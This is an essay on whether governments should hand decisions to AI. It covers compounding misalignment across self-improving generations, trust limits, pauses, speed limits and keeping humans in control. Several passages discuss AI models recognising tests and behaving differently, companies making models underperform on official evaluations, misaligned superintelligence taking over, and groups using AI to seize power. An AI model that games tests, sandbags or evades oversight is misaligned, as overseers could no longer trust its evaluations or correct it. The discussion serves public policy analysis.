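Bentham's Bulldog suggests banning powerful AI systems that serve one group's interests, or building the governing system through an international project. He also proposes acting only on plans that the leading models of several companies all support. That would help against one dishonest company, but the reader replied that only a few companies would need to conspire. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems controlled by a company wouldn't be virtuous, so his proposal wouldn't give them power. But a company could build a virtuous system, wait until governments had handed over power, and then retrain it.

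Making the machine impossible to alter would prevent anyone from capturing it, but would also make its mistakes permanent. It might be safer to require several independent bodies to agree to any change, much as countries do with their constitutions. This would slow both capture and correction.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to include a legal process for people to take back control. He also points out that people left in charge could make permanent mistakes, since humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. That is true, but people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, whereas they may be unable to recover it from a much more capable machine, whatever the law says. Waiting is therefore safer unless people are likely to do something irreversible in the meantime.

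### Trust across generations

Even if governments found good evidence that an AI system deserved their trust, that evidence would be about that system, not about a more capable successor it helped to build. The successor would have different weights, and training might have unintentionally given it different aims.

AI companies already face this problem. Anthropic argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new ones, but it also lists as a limitation that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A claim that a model is safer than its predecessor means only that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built", as the company put it in a post quoted by Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. ("Evals" are tests of a model's behaviour.)

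Small risks add up over many generations of a self-improving AI. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of keeping the intended values, the chance that 50 generations in a row keep them is about 61% (0.99^50). If each has a 99.9% chance, that figure rises to about 95%. At one generation a month, 50 generations would take just over four years.

Real generations wouldn't be independent, so the chance that all 50 keep the intended values could be higher. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the training method is sound and works every time, and a 1% chance that it is flawed and fails from the start. The whole series then has the same 99% chance of having the right values as any single generation. Better systems might also make alignment easier. If the risk of failure started at 1% and halved with each generation, the chance that all 50 kept the intended values would be about 98%.

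The chance could also be lower. More capable models may get better at passing tests without having the values the tests are meant to detect, and a system whose values had shifted slightly might be a poor judge of its successor. If the risk started at 1% and grew by a twentieth with each generation, the chance of getting through all 50 would be about 12%.

All these figures assume that a failure is final. If outside checks caught nine failures in ten, and developers went back to the previous version each time, a 1% risk of failure per generation would fall to about 0.1%. This would work only if the checks kept up with the models and didn't share the models' faults. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. That review may find errors, but it can't count as an independent check on Claude.

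It is harder to decide whether to trust morally reflective systems, because they are supposed to change their values. After 50 generations, a large change might be moral progress or an accumulation of errors, and people might not be able to tell which.

### What would justify limited trust

None of this rules out letting machines make some decisions. How much evidence people need depends on how soon they can check the results, whether they can undo a mistake, and how many similar decisions there are to learn from.

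| Decision | When people can check the result | Whether they can undo it | What would justify letting a machine decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic lights | Within days | Yes | A trial with shorter journeys and no more accidents |
| Approving benefit claims | Within months | Mostly | Fewer errors than staff make, for every group of claimants, and human appeals |
| Setting interest rates | After years, with much dispute | Partly | A long record of independently scored advice, and a committee able to overrule it |
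| Launching a military attack | Too late | No | No realistic test would be enough |

As a statistical rule of thumb, people need to see a machine make about 3,000 decisions without a serious error to be 95% confident that it makes one less than once in 1,000 decisions. A large benefits office might make that many decisions in a day. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would need 375 years. If a new generation of machines arrived every two months, each would make only one or two interest rate decisions before it was replaced.

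The rule also assumes that later decisions resemble earlier ones and that the machine behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A machine could also handle 3,000 small decisions perfectly and then misuse its authority in the first large one. One of Bentham's Bulldog's tests is running a company, but success at that would be limited evidence that a machine could be trusted with an army.

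Wrong decisions that are easy to reverse individually may be hard to reverse when software makes many of them at once. An office can correct one wrongly refused claim with a payment, but if the software wrongly refused a million claims overnight, some families could lose their homes before anyone fixed the error. Introducing a new system one district at a time would limit the damage and let people compare the results with those in districts that don't have it yet.

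Someone must also be able to enforce the limits. Rost suggests a narrow mandate that independent reviewers can enforce and that ends unless people renew it. Advisory limits can be weak, as an example from the European Union shows. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed law on strikes went beyond what the EU should decide. The rules allowed the European Commission to continue despite the objections. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because governments didn't support it.

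People have the most reason to keep control of decisions about the machine's own powers, who checks it, and how its successor is designed. If the machine makes a mistake about traffic lights, people can still notice and correct it, but a mistake in any of these decisions could leave them unable to do so.

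## Whether rapid growth would force people to defer

People who reject every argument for machine rule might still end up with it because they ran out of time. If a century of change happened in a decade, parliaments, courts and ministries might not be able to keep up and have to let machines decide.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the real crisis that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

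Rapid growth would speed up technological progress, but people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If people sped up too, history would take the same course in less time.

This could happen without explosive economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology has raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, or about 2.7 times in total. The same increase in ten years would take growth of roughly 10% a year, far below the 30% usually used to define explosive growth. They don't claim that incomes would rise even that fast, because new technology takes time to spread. Conversely, an economy could grow by 30% a year by building more of the same robots and factories, and might need few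 new laws.

### Ten years of laws in one year

Suppose a legislature has passed 100 major acts in ten years and now has to pass 100 in one. Its members have 1,200 hours a year for this work, so each act used to get 120 hours and would now get 12. AI advice makes research and drafting ten times faster:

| Work on one act | Hours before | Hours with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts and comparing options | 50 | 5 |
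| Drafting and checking the text | 30 | 3 |
| Hearing from the people affected | 15 | 15 |
| Arguing and bargaining | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 120 | 48 |

At 48 hours an act, the legislature can pass 25 acts a year. To pass all 100, members would have to cut hearings and debate from 40 hours an act to four, and they would probably approve most of what the machine had drafted.

They could instead divide into four groups that each handled 25 acts, much as committees divide the work now, though only a quarter of the members would then consider each act. They could also pass broad laws and leave the details to regulators.

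Regulators might be overwhelmed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and he expects AI-designed drugs to overload the process unless it is reformed. Some delays are easier to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. People can change a rule like that without giving a machine any authority.

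The tenfold rise in work is probably also an overestimate, because many laws have little to do with technology. If 30 of the 100 acts were responses to new technology, a tenfold acceleration would bring all 30 in one year, but the other 70 would still come at seven a year. The legislature would need to pass 37 acts that year rather than 100, which is much more manageable if it can already pass 25.

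Consultation, elections and learning from results are harder to speed up. A ministry can run 100 three-month consultations at once, but a farmers' union that used to answer three a year might have to answer 30. The union could use AI to write its answers and the ministry could use AI to summarise them, but the ministry might then learn little about what farmers think.

With four-year terms, voters would have to judge a government on up to 400 acts instead of 40. Technology would also change by 40 years' worth between elections, as if a parliament elected in 1985 had not faced voters again until 2025. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't make an election happen before the date a constitution sets, or show what a drug does over decades of use. A country could amend its constitution to hold elections more often, but voters would still need time to see what the government had done.

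If it takes two years to find out whether an act works, the legislature would pass about 20 more acts at the old pace before learning from the first. At the new pace it would pass 200, and could repeat the same mistake in all of them. Simulations could catch some mistakes earlier, but they would have to predict how people would react to the law, which Dubarle expected to be difficult for a governing machine.

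Rapid change would therefore put strong pressure on people to defer, but much less than if everything sped up tenfold. The pressure would be greatest where technology spreads as fast as software, as in cyberattacks and surveillance. It would be weaker in medicine or construction, where the slow adoption that limits economic growth also gives legislators more time.

### Which problems can wait

Legislators could reduce their workload by postponing some problems until they had trustworthy superintelligent advisers. Some people would postpone almost everything except alignment. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

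MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for example, there is less reason to spend heavily on the search now. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

Other problems would arise before superintelligent AI could help solve them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and would then control any superintelligence built there. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably arise before the danger of a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power alone.

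Some opportunities also disappear early. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the most recent major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it, and officials need years to learn a subject.

An agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have this reason to share, and it might break an agreement it had already signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

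Preparation can also affect how good the help is. An adviser that flatters politicians would be much less useful than one that challenges them, and developers are already making choices about this.

### Slowing down and keeping the option to pause

The most direct way to give people more time is to slow AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI so that safety research and society could catch up. The company expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

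For a pause to work, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggered the pause, what ended it, and who settled disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

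A pause would delay useful medicines along with dangerous systems. It could also fail if someone cheated. Anthropic notes that a laboratory might gain the lead by secretly continuing, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that their inputs have many other uses. Inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build.

Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would achieve much less and would mainly change who was in front. On 30 November, however, it announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

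He considered six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A company could take a few such delays and stay ahead, but it couldn't keep taking them indefinitely unless its rivals slowed down too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to make in a sudden burst later. Change would happen over a longer period, but people would have less time to prepare before it began. Starting early could also backfire if software turned out to have far more room for improvement than expected.

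### Speed limits for self-improvement

Governments could instead limit how fast AI improves. Ord mentions caps on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. He also wants reports of generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These would mean giving up little beyond some commercial secrecy, and could give governments warning that the cycles were getting shorter.

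A laboratory runs many loops at once and might report whichever one looked slowest. A cap on capability would be even harder to enforce, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it and a company could make a model do badly on the official tests.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. If a full cycle from one model to the next took two months, the wait would lengthen it by about a quarter.

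The two-week wait also sets a minimum generation time, and Ord shows mathematically that this is enough to rule out singular growth. But it would still allow up to 26 cycles a year. If each cycle made AI 1.5 times as capable, the total gain over a year would be about 38,000-fold. So the rule can't keep progress at a manageable speed unless something also limits the gain from each cycle. The wait is most useful for testing, provided the tests can find what is wrong.

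Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed in June that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access. The frontier would still advance, contrary to his argument, because another laboratory could use the model to build a better one. Howard's worry about power is more convincing, because a leading company that calls for caution while keeping its best research tool to itself may increase its lead.

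### Advisers for every branch

Slowing down gives legislatures and courts more time, but they also need to keep up with the executive. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. She wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have access to the most advanced AI. If a ministry's system produced a 2,000-page bill overnight, the legislature's system could check it for hidden powers by morning.

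This would require money, secure computers and changes to procurement rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas can't easily use the best publicly available models. This could also fail if all the branches bought their advisers from the same company, or from several companies whose models had the same faults.

*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by the political economist Andy Hall, adds that the company behind an AI agent can alter its behaviour at any time. In one of Hall's experiments, small changes to the wording of shareholder proposals easily reversed an AI system's advice on how to vote. In another, agents with different goals tried to govern themselves, but their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they got almost nothing done. Letting agents like these deliberate therefore doesn't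 guarantee quick decisions.

Giving each branch of government its own AI advisers can prevent one branch from gaining an advantage over the others, but it makes all of them more dependent on machines. Hadshar expects information to come so fast that people will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes a more basic objection, that whoever controls the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat the army and ignore the courts, so legal checks would survive only if the controller allowed it. There is some hope, according to the essay, if progress is slow, control of AI is widely shared, and no new generation of AI can overpower all the copies of the previous one.

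A commenter replied that dozens of rivals are building AI and that data centres depend on their host countries for energy and staff. The commenter also pointed out that the United States failed to establish stable governments in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite overwhelming military superiority. These are good reasons to doubt that one group would quickly take control, but they weaken if AI can replace the staff and soldiers whose cooperation the group would need.

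### People choose the ends

Another proposal is to let people choose the aims of policy and let machines work out how to achieve them. Anthropic's engineers already work somewhat like this when they give Claude a goal without telling it which method to use. The proposal would save legislators a lot of time, because they could debate a page of aims instead of hundreds of pages of rules.

But choosing the means often involves further choices about ends. Suppose a legislature tells a machine to halve hospital waiting times without spending more. The machine could move surgeons from small towns to cities, give smokers lower priority, or take money from mental health care. Voters would care about all of these. The legislature could rule them out in advance, but only if it had thought of them.

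It could instead require the machine to refer such questions back. If each of 100 acts a year raised 20 questions, members would have 2,000 to settle. Even if they spent all of their 1,200 hours a year on these questions, they would have only 36 minutes for each. In practice, the machine would have to decide which questions were important enough to refer, and that is also a judgement about ends.

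People often find out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up to get it. A government might drop its target for hospital waiting times after learning that meeting it would mean closing rural hospitals. If the machine simply carried out the original instruction, it would meet a target the government no longer wanted.

Instructions can also conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it has been told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. They want developers to settle such cases in advance. This would help with foreseeable conflicts, but Hall is right that many political disagreements come from differences in values that no amount of intelligence can remove.

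The division between ends and means works best for narrow tasks with few side effects, such as timing traffic lights. Hall wants human approval for the most important decisions and less oversight elsewhere, since requiring approval for every decision would lose the speed that made the machine attractive. People, rather than the machine, should probably decide which decisions are important.

### Decisions that expire

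A legislature that has to act quickly can make its decisions temporary. A law might expire after two years unless members renewed it, and by then they would know more about its effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary rules for claiming resources in space, and "if-then" agreements that take effect only when something specific happens. The trigger could be AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Countries may find it easier to accept a rule that binds them only in circumstances they think unlikely.

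Renewals take time too. If a legislature passed 100 acts a year and each expired after two years, it would soon have 100 renewals a year to consider on top of 100 new acts. Members might approve the renewals without much thought. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 provisions of the Patriot Act that had been due to expire. Expiry dates are therefore more useful for a few important decisions than for every law.

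A machine's permissions should expire, but limits on its authority should stay in force until people remove them. When its authority to set benefit rates lapses, for example, the decision returns to people. If a limit lapsed instead, a busy or divided legislature could give the machine more power by doing nothing. Even then, an expiry date can't reverse some actions, such as a military attack or sending a probe out of the solar system.

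### Where governments stand

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and be kept away from bad actors.

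Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

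Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says the Manchester summit will take place on 27–28 November 2027, and that the institute will publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. If progress ran ten times faster than usual, a decade's worth of change would happen during a year of negotiation.

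The proposed compact is mainly about controlling AI systems and the companies that build them. It doesn't specify which public decisions people must make themselves, so it might permit a minister to have the power to overrule a machine but never dare to use it. It would need more detail to protect human decision-making as well as the ability to switch systems off.

The United States is the largest obstacle. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. His administration has instead reached an agreement in which several leading companies commit to police themselves.

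More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, have backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control and compulsory testing before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported in September that neither the United States nor China, which dominate AI development, supported it. Britain had not signed it either.

### Losing to a country that doesn't wait

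A country that insists on human decisions might lose to one that doesn't. *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, by Marr, argues similarly that if politicians ordered the big Western companies to stop developing AI, it would leap ahead in China. This is a good argument against the West stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China, although Marr doubts that Britain could bring one about.

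A country can also develop AI as fast as its rivals without letting the AI make its decisions. Whether that country would fall behind depends on the kind of decision. A government that passes 25 well-considered laws may do better than one whose machines write 100, especially if nobody has checked the machines' goals. A rival that lets AI make its decisions also risks losing control to its own systems.

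Speed matters much more in defence. Burnham told MPs that a November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI, and that there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. If malicious software can spread through a network in seconds, a department that waits for a minister's approval before disconnecting an infected computer will lose the network.

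People can make some of these decisions in advance. A legislature could authorise software to disconnect government computers immediately, require a human review within hours, and forbid the software to counterattack. Disconnecting a computer by mistake is inconvenient but easy to reverse, while a mistaken counterattack could start a war. The decision is harder when waiting for a person and acting wrongly could both be disastrous, as in an apparent nuclear attack. A rival's faster machines would increase the pressure to automate the response, but they would also leave less time to discover that the warning was false.
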